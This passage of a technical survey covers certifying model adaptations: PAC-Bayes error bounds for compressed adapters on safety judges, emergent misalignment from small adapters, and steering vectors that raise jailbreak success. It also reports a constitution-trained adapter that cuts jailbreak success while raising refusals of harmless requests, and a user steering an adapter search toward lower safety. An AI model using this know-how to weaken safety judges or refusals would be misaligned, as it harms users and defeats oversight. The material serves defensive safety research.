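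This is the simplest form of a *PAC-Bayes bound*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The shares P form the *prior*. The general form also covers a system that draws its setting at random from some distribution Q. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)),

which grows as Q moves away from the prior. If Q puts all its weight on a single setting, this reduces to ln(1/P(h)) again.

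A convenient prior gives larger shares to settings with shorter descriptions. If a setting takes L bits to write down, its share is roughly 2⁻ᴸ and its penalty roughly 0.69L. A setting of the five adapters takes 18 bits. A newly trained adapter usually takes millions of bits, but if training and rounding can reduce it to 80, then certifying it is like certifying one item on a menu of 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, possibilities. The penalty is still manageable because it grows with the logarithm of that number.

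### Certificates for small adapters on safety judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this idea to safety judges, which are language models that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. A company that adapts such a judge to its own list of prohibited content would want to know how often the adapted judge will be wrong.

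Lamb and colleagues' most compact adapter, LoRA-GT, builds on the method of Morris and colleagues, which trains coefficients on fixed random matrices. In its smallest form, it has one coefficient per layer. After ordinary training, each coefficient is rounded to −s, 0 or s and stored in two bits, so a judge with 32 layers needs 64 bits for its coefficients. A separate 16-bit scale s for every layer would add 512 bits, for a total of 576. LoRA-GT instead uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total to 80. A few more bits record the random seed and how the file is compressed. The base model and the random matrices add nothing, because the developer fixes them (or the recipe for generating them) in advance.

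Lamb and colleagues then measure the judge's error rate r̂ on the same n examples that trained it. Using training data would normally make the result too optimistic, but here the bound holds for every possible adapter at once, so it remains valid however training chose among them. Instead of the square-root formula, they use a tighter one that is equivalent to finding the largest true error rate r for which

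kl(r̂‖r) ≤ (C + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n.

Here C is the penalty for description length, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses with probabilities r̂ and r. On average this lowers the bound by about 1.5 points.

They tested five judges on four benchmarks. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, with eight billion weights, the results at 95 per cent confidence were:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA (%) | Test error, LoRA-GT (%) | Certified bound, LoRA-GT (%) |
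|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7 | 15.8 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 26.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 17.8 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 16.9 |

With 300,000 examples, the bound is less than a point above the measured error. With 792, it is more than twice the measured error, though still informative. Ordinary LoRA adapters took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe, and their bound was 100 per cent in every case. They were still more accurate judges than the certifiable adapter, by two to six points in this table.

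Rounding accounts for some of the loss in the other results. Across 60 trained adapters, rounding to two bits raised the error on the training examples by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 for four bits. Two bits still gave better certificates on the two small benchmarks, where the length penalty dominates, but four bits gave better ones on average on the two large benchmarks.

A less accurate judge can get a better certificate because its description is shorter. On Egida, Lamb and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among versions of a Llama Guard model with one billion weights. The version with the best certificate had a bound of 39.4 per cent and a test error of 20.4 per cent. The version that did best on held-out examples had a bound of 56.8 per cent but a test error of 16.8 per cent. Someone who ranked candidate components by their certificates would have approved the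 less accurate version.

Held-out data can also certify a model more simply. On Egida, the ordinary LoRA adapter in the table misjudged about 19 of 196 test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, with an allowance for having picked the best of six versions, bounds its true error at about 21 per cent. That is far below the 36 per cent certified for LoRA-GT, which is a less accurate judge. Lamb and colleagues' own comparison supports this. The simpler bound became tighter once about 10 per cent of the training data was held back on the two small benchmarks, and about 1 per cent on Aegis. Compression is therefore most useful when labels are too scarce to hold any back. A developer with a menu of approved components already has short descriptions, but can usually get a better certificate by testing the menu on fresh data.

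Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier loss of the judges' probabilities. Since that loss is convex and the bound holds for all adapters on a base model at once, an operator could combine several certified adapters by averaging their probabilities, and the Brier loss of the average would be no higher than the weighted average of their bounds. Only the weaker factor-of-two limit would apply to a majority vote.

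### What a certified error rate leaves open

These bounds assume that the certification examples are independent draws from the cases the judge will evaluate in use. Those cases depend on the model the judge monitors, so Lamb and colleagues require that model's weights, system prompt and method of generating text, as well as the mix of incoming requests, to stay the same. The examples can be attacks, as they are in Egida, but an attacker who studies the judge and changes tactics produces a different distribution. After any such change, an operator can certify the same adapter again with one pass over a newly labelled sample.

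Each bound is specific to the answers in its benchmark. The answers in BeaverTails came from a single model, Alpaca-7B, so the bound of 16.9 per cent concerns judging that model's answers. Egida's answers came from ten models. If each supplied a tenth of them, a judge could be wrong about every answer from three models and still be within a bound of 36 per cent.

The average error rate also gives equal weight to blocking a harmless answer and passing a harmful one. If one answer in ten were harmful, a judge that approved everything would have an error rate of 10 per cent, lower than every bound in the table. A developer who cares mainly about missed harms would need a separate bound for harmful answers, with n as the number of those answers alone.

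A setting adapted to one user will run on that user's requests, but the certification sample usually represents everyone's. The system could fail every time for a user who sends one in every thousand requests, yet this would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average failure rate. Testing every setting on the same 10,000 tasks will not reveal this problem unless the tester also draws tasks from the users or groups that each setting will serve.

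### Small adapters can have large effects

A short description limits how far an adapter's measured error can differ from its true error, but not how much the adapter changes the model. Switching on an adapter that reversed every verdict of a safety judge would take only one bit. Its certificate would be very tight and would correctly show a very high error rate, so the danger lies in changes that the test doesn't measure.

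A change that takes very few bits to describe can alter a language model substantially. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 13 values, which occupy 26 bytes (208 bits), and the model scored 91 per cent on school-level maths. Training just one value raised the score by about four points. When the 13 values were trained on worked solutions instead, the model scored only 83 per cent.

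Research on *emergent misalignment* shows that the changes can be harmful and reach far beyond the training task. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns something narrow, such as writing insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. They sampled 800 answers to eight questions unrelated to code. With the smallest adapter, of rank 1, 10.4 per cent of the answers were coherent and misaligned. The figure fell to 7.4 per cent at rank 8, 5.1 per cent at rank 32 and 1.3 per cent at rank 64. In a separate comparison, training all the weights gave 0.3 per cent.

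Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow skill by itself, so training strengthens a tendency the model already has, which happens to produce insecure code. The evidence for a trend with rank is limited, because it comes from one training run per rank and models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed no such pattern. Training all the weights is not a safe alternative, since doing so on bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22 per cent of the time.

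In an earlier experiment, reported in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a related Qwen model, with three runs at each. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, but the rates were only around 2 per cent, and two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. The two studies differ on which rank is worst, but neither gives any reason to assume that a small adapter has only mild effects.

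The adapter doesn't have to change much of the model either. Pepe and Tipirneni (2025), in *emergent misalignment on a budget*, adapted a single layer of a 32-billion-weight model and still produced broad misalignment. The effect was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it in a 14-billion-weight model with a single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice. They also found that forty examples of good advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against later bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, bad training could misalign the model again.

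Even a single rank-one adapter contains thousands of values, so these misaligned adapters have far longer descriptions than LoRA-GT's 80 bits. The experiments therefore don't establish that an 80-bit adapter can cause broad misalignment. But they show that if a developer certified an adapter on coding requests alone, the bound could be valid even while one in ten answers to other questions was malicious.

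Testers may be able to predict which prompts are most likely to elicit harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the base model's internal activations on the harmful training data with its activations on 822 other prompts. The closer a prompt's activations were to those on the training data, the more harmful the adapted model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73. Testers can compute this distance before training, so it could help them choose test prompts for a new component. This is only a statistical tendency, so a prompt far from the training data could still elicit a harmful answer.

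### Certifying whether to adapt at all

A low error rate doesn't establish that an adapted system is better than the one it replaces. Ariq and colleagues therefore bound the difference

D = R(adapted) − R(baseline),

where R is the average loss on the cases the system now faces and the developer chooses the baseline in advance. The system adopts the change only if the upper bound on D is below zero, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

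Bounding the difference between the candidate's loss and the baseline's is much more informative than bounding each loss separately. In one of their examples, the loss is 0.2 + 0.6x for the baseline and 0.1 + 0.6x for the candidate, where x is 0 or 1 depending on the input. The candidate is better by 0.1 on every input. But if the mix of inputs is unknown, the candidate's loss could be as high as 0.7 and the baseline's as low as 0.2, so separate bounds can't rule out the candidate being worse by 0.5.

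The method is meant to use old, labelled data to judge a candidate under new conditions. In a constructed test, one type of input made up 20 per cent of the old data and 80 per cent of the new. The candidate was worse than the baseline by 0.576 on the old data and better by the same amount on the new. A certificate that used only the size of the shift never accepted the candidate, because a shift of that size could have gone the other way. A certificate that also used the shift's direction accepted the candidate in all 1,000 repetitions and never accepted a harmful one. This worked because the relation between inputs and correct labels stayed the same.

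Unlabelled data cannot confirm that the relation between inputs and correct labels has stayed the same. Ariq and colleagues prove this with two situations that have identical inputs, but where every correct label is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Someone must therefore either assume that the relation is stable or collect new labels.

On real data the certificates were safe but very cautious. On Covertype, a forest-cover dataset, they rejected every update, including some that would have raised the error rate by up to 2.75 points in the planned experiments. However, a direct check with 10,000 new labels found that some of the rejected updates were small improvements. For image-recognition networks the bound was too loose to be useful, and certifying unrestricted adaptation of neural networks in this way remains an open problem.

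The direct check fits approved components well. Given a fixed library of H components and u labelled cases from the new conditions, Ariq and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every random mixture of the components satisfies

D ≤ D̂ + √(2 ln(H/δ) / u),

where D̂ is the observed difference on the labelled cases. The operator may use the same cases to choose the coefficients. For a convex loss, the bound also covers averaged predictions. For blended adapters, each setting has to count as a separate member of the library. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.0 points for five components and 5.5 points for the menu of 161,051 settings.

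This works for a change that affects many people, such as a new default setting, but barely works for one person. Suppose a user labels ten pairs of answers, as in the experiments with HyRe, and the library has five heads. The margin is 96 points, so the adapted model could pass only if it got all ten pairs right and the baseline got all ten wrong. Certifying an observed improvement of one point would take about 92,000 labels. Sharper inequalities reduce that number when the two versions rarely disagree, but ten labels are still far too few to establish a small gain.

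## Combining a fixed set of steering vectors

The averaging arguments for prediction heads don't apply to steering vectors, so people have to test what a mixture of vectors does. Recent tests show that mixing a few fixed vectors can adapt a model to a new task from a dozen examples, and that a vector for an apparently harmless trait can weaken the model's refusals.

### Searching for a recipe

In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) made five steering vectors for reasoning tasks and five for safety tasks, then kept them fixed. The reasoning vectors follow the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The safety vectors cover fairness, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and two others, named refusal and lawfulness in the main text but safety and honesty in the appendix. They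 made each vector from contrasting prompts that instructed the model to act as if it had a trait or its opposite. Making each vector took less than five minutes and required no examples from the tasks.

To adapt the model, they add a mixture of the five vectors to its activations h, giving h′ = h + Vα. The columns of V are the five vectors, and α is the list of their coefficients, which they call a recipe. Each coefficient can range from −2 to 2, and they add the mixture at about ten layers. The search has to choose only these five coefficients, even though each activation consists of thousands of numbers.

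The search uses twelve labelled examples, some of which the model already answers correctly. When the model gets an example wrong, a recipe's score rises by the amount it adds to the log-probability of the right answer, typically between 1 and 3. The score falls by 20 if the recipe turns a right answer wrong, and by 10 if it only makes the model less confident in a right answer. A recipe that gains 1.5 on each of six wrong answers but makes the model less confident in one right answer therefore scores 9 − 10 = −1, which is worse than the score of 0 for leaving the model unchanged. The search tries 50 recipes spread across the permitted range, then 350 more chosen much as Kulkarni and colleagues chose theirs.

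Han and colleagues tested nine tasks on three open models with seven or eight billion weights, and steering raised the score in all 27 cases. They report an average gain of 8.2 per cent relative to the unsteered scores, or about 4.6 points. The refusal score on Mistral-7B rose from 49.7 to 79.2, which accounts for almost a quarter of the total gain. Six gains were smaller than one point.

Much of the benefit seems to come from mixing vectors. When the researchers picked the best single vector at one of four strengths, the average gain was only about 1.8 points, and the score fell in 11 of the 27 cases. However, they picked from just 20 settings, while the search for mixtures tried 400, so the longer search may explain part of the difference.

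### When the vectors do not fit the task

To see what happens with unsuitable components, the researchers used the safety vectors for the reasoning tasks on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | No steering | Reasoning vectors | Safety vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.1 | 72.3 | 65.4 |
| Social reasoning | 72.3 | 73.1 | 69.5 |
| Arithmetic | 59.6 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Logic | 64.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Letter counting | 54.0 | 58.0 | 55.5 |

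The safety vectors did worse than the reasoning vectors on every task, but they fell below the unsteered model only on social reasoning and arithmetic. (The paper gives identical results for code and logic, down to the spread between runs, so one of them may be a copying error.)

Those two losses matter because the search could have left the model unchanged by setting every coefficient to zero, but it chose recipes that hurt performance because they scored well on twelve examples. A coverage failure can therefore leave a user worse off than no adaptation, and the penalty for spoiling right answers doesn't reliably prevent this. An operator would need to compare the recipe with the unsteered model on fresh examples. Repeating the search also helps, because results varied more between runs with the safety vectors than with the reasoning vectors on all five tasks. For code, the standard deviation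 across five runs was 6.5 points with the safety vectors and 0.4 with the reasoning vectors.

Adding a few irrelevant vectors to the reasoning set did much less damage. Most scores barely changed, although the logic score fell from 69.3 to 65.0 with one set of additions and to 62.9, below the unsteered score, with another.

Even suitable recipes lowered accuracy on five grammar tests, by an average of 2.4 per cent across the nine tasks. The recipe for letter counting improved performance on its own task by 5.2 per cent but lowered grammar accuracy by 4.2 per cent, so it was hardly worth using.

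### What a readable recipe shows

A recipe is five named numbers, but the names don't always indicate what the recipe is good for, which makes it harder to audit than it looks. Some recipes match intuition. The best one for code raised conscientiousness and lowered openness, which suits a task that rewards care more than exploration. But the best recipe for reducing bias relied mostly on honesty and lowered fairness.

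The test's questions may explain the role of honesty. In one, Patricia and Michael often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is weak. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model that answers this way when information is missing will do well whether or not it tends to be fair.

The lower fairness coefficient may have a geometric explanation. Suppose the fairness vector is (1, 0), the honesty vector is (0.6, 0.8), and the shift that best reduces bias is (0.3, 0.8). Producing this shift requires applying honesty at 1 and fairness at −0.3. The mixture still moves the activations 0.3 units in the fairness direction, because the honesty vector alone moves them 0.6. An auditor can check for this by measuring how far the whole mixture moves the activations along each named direction. If the movement along fairness is also negative, the two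 aims probably conflict inside the model. Han and colleagues think both overlap and real conflict occur.

A recipe therefore records exactly what the operator applied, but a vector's name is a poor guide to its effect when it is combined with other vectors.

### Side effects on refusals

Han and colleagues checked their recipes for damage to grammar but not for damage to refusals under attack. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured this for single vectors. They steered three models towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and then sent them harmful requests, both plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. These are the averages over all traits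 and types of request:

| Model | No steering (%) | Steering (%) | Refusal direction removed (%) | Learned repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Some individual results were much worse than the averages. On Llama-8B, the success rate for the worst combination of trait and attack was 51.2 per cent with steering, compared with a worst rate of 4.7 per cent without it. Even a vector that only made Qwen-7B's answers shorter, which has no obvious bearing on safety, raised the average success rate by 8 points.

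The likely reason is that refusal depends heavily on a few directions in the model's activations, and a vector for another trait can overlap with them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), an earlier audit that Li and Kasneci build on, found that the amount of overlap with the main refusal direction predicts how much safety declines. Removing that overlap from the vector helped only partly, as the table's fourth column also shows. In the audit, steering also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

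### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Since the known refusal direction doesn't capture the whole problem, Li and Kasneci learn a separate direction to remove from each vector. If v is the steering vector and r is the learned direction, with length one, the repaired vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r,

which they then stretch back to the length of v. For example, if v = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), subtraction leaves (0, 4) and stretching gives (0, 5).

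Training searches for the r that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, subject to two limits. The repaired vector must affect the intended trait nearly as much as the original vector does, in the same way, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. Whenever a candidate violates a limit, training gives that limit more weight.

The repair brought average attack success below the unsteered level on both Qwen models and within a point of it on Llama-8B. It also worked against three kinds of attack that training had not included. The repaired vectors kept about 105 per cent of the intended effect on Qwen-7B, 113 per cent on Llama-8B and 88 per cent on Qwen-14B. Figures above 100 per cent may partly reflect the stretching, which strengthens whatever remains of the vector. On borderline but harmless requests, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Steering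 at full strength lowered Llama-8B's score on school-level maths by about six points, and the repaired vectors lowered it slightly more.

These results have no formal guarantee. The optimisation problem is nonconvex, so training can produce a direction that isn't the best one, and the finished vector may slightly exceed either limit. Training also measures refusal by the probability of certain words in the first four tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer, which is only a proxy for whether the whole answer is safe. On Llama-8B, training used strengths of plus and minus 0.5, and at a strength of 1.5 the repaired corrigibility vector still raised the success rate of one attack by 12.5 points.

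Each vector also needs its own repair, which takes about 90 minutes on one processor for the smaller models. Li and Kasneci tried a shared repair on a sycophancy vector for Qwen-7B, removing the average of the directions learned for the three traits. The vector then raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6, whereas its own repair brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a different partial remedy, which adds examples of refusal to the data used to make a compliance vector. This cut attack success from 36 to 5 per cent on plain requests, but only from 93 to 76 per cent against an adaptive attack.

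A mixture of repaired vectors isn't necessarily safe. If training removed the same direction r from every vector, no mixture could contain any of it, because r·(av₁* + bv₂*) = 0 for all coefficients a and b. But the learned directions differ between traits, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). A repaired power-seeking vector may therefore reintroduce what training removed from the corrigibility vector. A developer could remove every learned direction from every vector, but this might remove too much of the intended effect. In one test on Qwen-7B, removing two directions from the power-seeking vector left less than half of the effect that remained after removing one.

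### Why two vectors interfere

Even a single steering vector can be unreliable. Earlier work found that a vector which works on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) built on this work by studying 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model. It found that vectors worked more reliably when the pairs of examples used to build them gave similar differences in activation, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. A reviewer can measure both properties before running the steered model.

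Steering vectors work less well when two are applied at once. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or the use of emojis, and tuned the layer and strength for each one. They then applied the vectors in pairs, testing five ways of combining them on each of two models. On a scale from 0 to 100, the traits scored 15.7 to 40.1 points lower than when each vector was applied alone. They describe this as a reduction of at least 15 per cent, but the smallest loss is about 22 per cent of the original strength.

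Every method involved a trade-off between preserving the traits and keeping the text coherent. Adding both vectors at full strength preserved more of the traits in some cases, but the text scored only 37 to 56 out of 100 for coherence. Rescaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them gave coherence scores of 76 to 97, but trait scores fell by 20 to 40 points. With four vectors, most methods either produced no sign of the requested traits or produced their opposites. Dilution explains some of this, because averaging four vectors at a fixed overall strength gives each one a quarter of that strength. But the methods that add vectors at full strength also did worse with four, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

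Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, identify three geometric causes: vectors can overlap, oppose each other or differ in size. If a system adds vectors u and v, the activations move along u's own direction by

|u| + c|v|,

where |u| and |v| are the lengths and c is the cosine of the angle between them. In one Llama model, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45. If they were equally long, adding both would leave each with only 55 per cent of its intended movement. The vectors for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so each would get 146 per cent.

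When two steering vectors partly oppose each other, a difference in length can reverse the shorter one's effect instead of only weakening it. Among the personality traits that Ghasemi and colleagues tested, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with that ratio had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would move the activations along the shorter one by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 times its length, which is backwards. This would only disappoint the user if the shorter vector set a writing style, but if an operator had added it to strengthen refusals, the longer vector could cancel that protection.

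One method Subbiah and colleagues tried removes from the second vector its component along the first. For two opposed vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.45, this restores the first to its full effect but cuts the second from 55 per cent of its full effect to about 35 per cent. The outcome therefore depends on which vector the operator puts first.

### Rotating instead of adding

Ghasemi and colleagues propose replacing addition with a single rotation. Their method splits each activation into a part that lies in the space spanned by the chosen traits' directions and a remainder, which it leaves unchanged. It then rotates the first part towards a target without changing its length. The target combines the traits' directions using weights that depend on the token. A trait's weight is zero if the activation already has a positive component along that trait's direction, and otherwise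 is proportional to the size of the negative component. Suppose the first part is (−3, −4), with one number for each of two traits. The weights are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the rotated part is (3, 4), which is positive for both traits and still has length 5.

This improved results most for traits that models resist. On pairs of traits drawn from deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy, the average score on a ten-point scale was about 1.7 without steering, 1.7 to 2.5 with addition and 3.4 to 4.0 with the new method. Coherence was slightly higher with the new method than with addition. For combinations of three conversational tones, the advantage was small, and addition scored slightly higher on two of the three models.

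The gain depends on treating the traits jointly. Rotating towards empathy and sycophancy separately and then merging the results left sycophancy at about 2 out of 10, whatever the order, while the joint rotation raised it to 3.4. The best version also adds a small push after the rotation for traits that are nearly absent. On one model, doubling that push lowered coherence from 82 to 57, so this method also needs a limit on strength.

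Rotation makes approval easier in some ways. The change to each activation stays inside the space that the approved directions span, and an operator chooses only which traits to raise or lower, so there are fewer settings to test. But the amount of steering varies from token to token, so an auditor would need both the text and the setting to reconstruct the steering that was applied. Ghasemi and colleagues tested coherence and general ability but not resistance to jailbreaks, and they recommend testing combined settings before deployment. Their method is also better at inducing deception, so its success at combining traits is not evidence that the combinations are safe.

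### What an approval has to name

An approval should identify each vector by a hash of its values and state what effect a positive coefficient has. In *Steer2Adapt*, a positive coefficient on "neuroticism" makes the model act calm and emotionally stable, while one on "sycophancy" makes it agree with the user more. An auditor who relied on the names would misread one of the vectors.

The approval should also cover only one exact model. Han and colleagues found that the best recipe for the same task differed substantially between models. Safety effects also differed in Li and Kasneci's tests, where subtracting the trait vectors usually lowered attack success on the Qwen models but raised the success of one attack on Llama-8B by an average of 23.6 points at the largest strength.

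The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of vector. Ghasemi and colleagues added vectors for the same pair of traits at different layers of a Llama model, and the score ranged from 0.7 to 6.1 out of 10. At the layer with the highest score, coherence fell to 50 out of 100. The angles between vectors also change with depth, so an approved pair of vectors that are unrelated at one layer can be opposed at another.

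Testing a vector at one strength reveals little about its effects at higher strengths. The unrepaired corrigibility vector raised Llama-8B's compliance with plain harmful requests by 0.7 points at a strength of 0.5, by 16.1 points at 1.0 and by 43.7 points at 1.5. The permitted range also has to specify the sign. *Steer2Adapt* allows every coefficient to go as low as −2, including the one on its safety vector. The negative side of that vector comes from prompts that tell the model to help with any request regardless of harm. A user could lead the search to a negative safety coefficient by supplying twelve examples in which compliance was the right answer.

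Finally, the approval must specify which vectors may be used together and how the system combines them. If each of the five coefficients could take any value from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, there would be about 116 million settings. The error bounds for a finite menu can cover that many, but they hold only for the kinds of request in the test sample. A stricter approval could allow three strengths per vector and no more than two vectors at a time. That leaves 106 settings, including no steering at all, and a sixth vector would add 48 more. Testers could try every setting on harmful requests, borderline requests and ordinary tasks.

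## Averaging and scaling approved weight changes

Developers can also confine adaptation to approved changes in a model's weights. They can average several fine-tuned models, or add an adapter at a strength the operator chooses. A single adapter is simple enough to test across its full range of strengths. Combinations are harder to approve because merging can weaken an ability or safeguard that one of the components had.

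### Model soups and rewarded soups

Developers often fine-tune many versions of a model with different training settings, keep the most accurate one and discard the others. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of the versions instead. They fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They also tested the results on five sets of images that differ from ImageNet, such as sketches:

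| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the five other sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Average of all the weights | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Average of all the outputs | 81.2 | 50.8 |

A greedy soup starts with the most accurate model and tries adding the others one at a time, keeping each only if the new average does at least as well on held-out data. The average of all 72 models, made without this check, was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the best single model but did best on the other images.

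In 2023, Rame and colleagues extended averaging to models fine-tuned on different rewards. Their *rewarded soups* interpolate between such models, as Hu, Minixhofer and Collier explain in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025). For example, an operator could combine a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness, using coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 for a user who cares more about helpfulness. The approved components would then be whole models, and the operator could adapt the system to a new user without further training.

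### Why averaging often works

Averaging tends to work because models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay in one region of low error. Wortsman and colleagues plotted the error on a plane through CLIP and two models fine-tuned from it. All three lay in a single low-error region, and the lowest error was often at a point between the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning with very large steps can move a model out of that region, and averaging the outputs then worked better than averaging the weights.

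The guarantees for averaged predictions don't extend to averaged weights, because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Let f(θ) be a model's output on one input, m the midpoint between the weights θ₁ and θ₂, and d = θ₁ − θ₂. If the two models are close together,

½[f(θ₁) + f(θ₂)] ≈ f(m) + ⅛ dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at m, which measures how sharply the output curves as the weights change. The guarantees concern the left-hand side, the average of two outputs, whereas a soup produces f(m). If the output were linear in the weights, H would be zero and the two would agree. But a network multiplies the weights in one layer by those in the next. In the earlier toy network, where both models output 0 but the averaged weights return the input x, the last term is exactly −x and accounts for the whole gap.

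The gap grows with the square of the distance between the models. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, which helps explain why the soups in the table did about as well as the averaged outputs. But two models can have nearly equal average accuracy and still give very different answers to a few inputs, and one such answer may be enough to cause a safety failure. The models in that soup had also all learned the same task, so the result is weak evidence about merging models that have learned different tasks.

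### One adapter with one dial

The simplest permitted set has one adapter and one coefficient. If ΔW is the approved weight change, every permitted model has weights W + αΔW, so the settings form a line. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built an adapter of this kind to make a model safer.

They started from Claude's constitution, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. Claude Opus 5 used it to write about 18,000 documents, mostly stories about AI characters behaving well, along with some conversations about dilemmas. They then produced a control corpus of the same size and style from a handbook about careful work. Its documents covered topics such as gardening and home repair and left out ethics altogether. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one LoRA adapter on each corpus and took the difference:

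ΔW = ΔW(constitution) − ΔW(control).

The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two adapters share, such as the style of the text, and leave the effect of the values. Training included no jailbreaks or harmful requests.

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion weights. PAIR is an attack in which a second model keeps refining a single message, while Crescendo and ActorAttack work up to the harmful request over a conversation. These are approximate averages over three training runs, with α = 1:

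| Measure (%) | No adapter | Control | Constitution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fixed jailbreak templates | 56 | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| Attack success, PAIR | 44 | 99 | 19 | 3 |
| Attack success, Crescendo | 99 | 98 | 89 | 75 |
| Attack success, ActorAttack | 95 | 89 | 77 | 59 |
| Leaks of embarrassing information in a simulated office | 39 | 41 | 2 | 3 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, XSTest | 5 | 9 | 22 | 24 |
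| Refusals of harmless requests, OR-Bench-Hard | 76 | 59 | 80 | 85 |
| Programming tasks passed | 46 | 39 | 21 | 25 |

The difference adapter cut the average success rate of the two multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points, from 97 to 67 per cent. Steering the model along a refusal direction cut it by 8 points, and written safety instructions cut it by 4.

The adapter also made the model less useful. Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points with the difference adapter and two similar defences. The model passed little more than half as many programming tasks as before, though they describe the overall loss of usefulness as moderate. The effects were somewhat smaller and more variable in three other model families.

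Results differed widely between the training runs behind these averages. At the same strength, the three difference adapters raised refusals on XSTest by 7, 16 and 35 points. The adapter with the largest rise also gave the most protection against multi-turn attacks, at 41 points compared with 24 and 25 for the others. An approval should therefore cover a specific adapter file, because retraining with the same recipe can produce a noticeably different component.

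Inspecting a component's training data before approving it can miss harmful effects. The control adapter was trained on a harmless corpus, yet it weakened the model against five of the six single-message attacks, and the success rate of PAIR rose from 44 to 99 per cent. The sixth attack, which rephrases requests in the past tense, became less successful. The multi-turn attacks already succeeded almost every time, so their results could hardly show any further damage.

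The control adapter weakened the model's defences whether it was added to the model's weights or subtracted from them (α = −1). Yet subtracting it from the constitution adapter improved protection against PAIR and the multi-turn attacks. Someone who had tested the two parts separately and assumed their effects would add up would have predicted the opposite. Lowet and Kurzeja think that training on either corpus pulls the model away from its usual style, which weakens its safety training, and that the subtraction cancels this shift.

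### What a sweep can find

Because the settings lie on a line, testers can try points along it. Lowet and Kurzeja ran the difference adapter at strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 and found a smooth trade-off, in which stronger protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. They suggest that an operator could raise the strength during a conversation that looks like an attack. They didn't test attackers who know the adapter's weights and use them to optimise their attacks.

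A sweep can also reveal a coverage failure. Suppose an operator wants multi-turn attacks to fail nine times in ten while the model refuses no more than one harmless request in ten. If no strength in the permitted range meets both targets, the operator needs a new component. With several coefficients, a better combination may exist even if the search doesn't find it.

A full sweep is rarely practical with several coefficients. Covering strengths from 0 to 1.25 in steps of 0.05 takes 26 settings for one adapter, but five adapters at eleven strengths each have 161,051 combinations.

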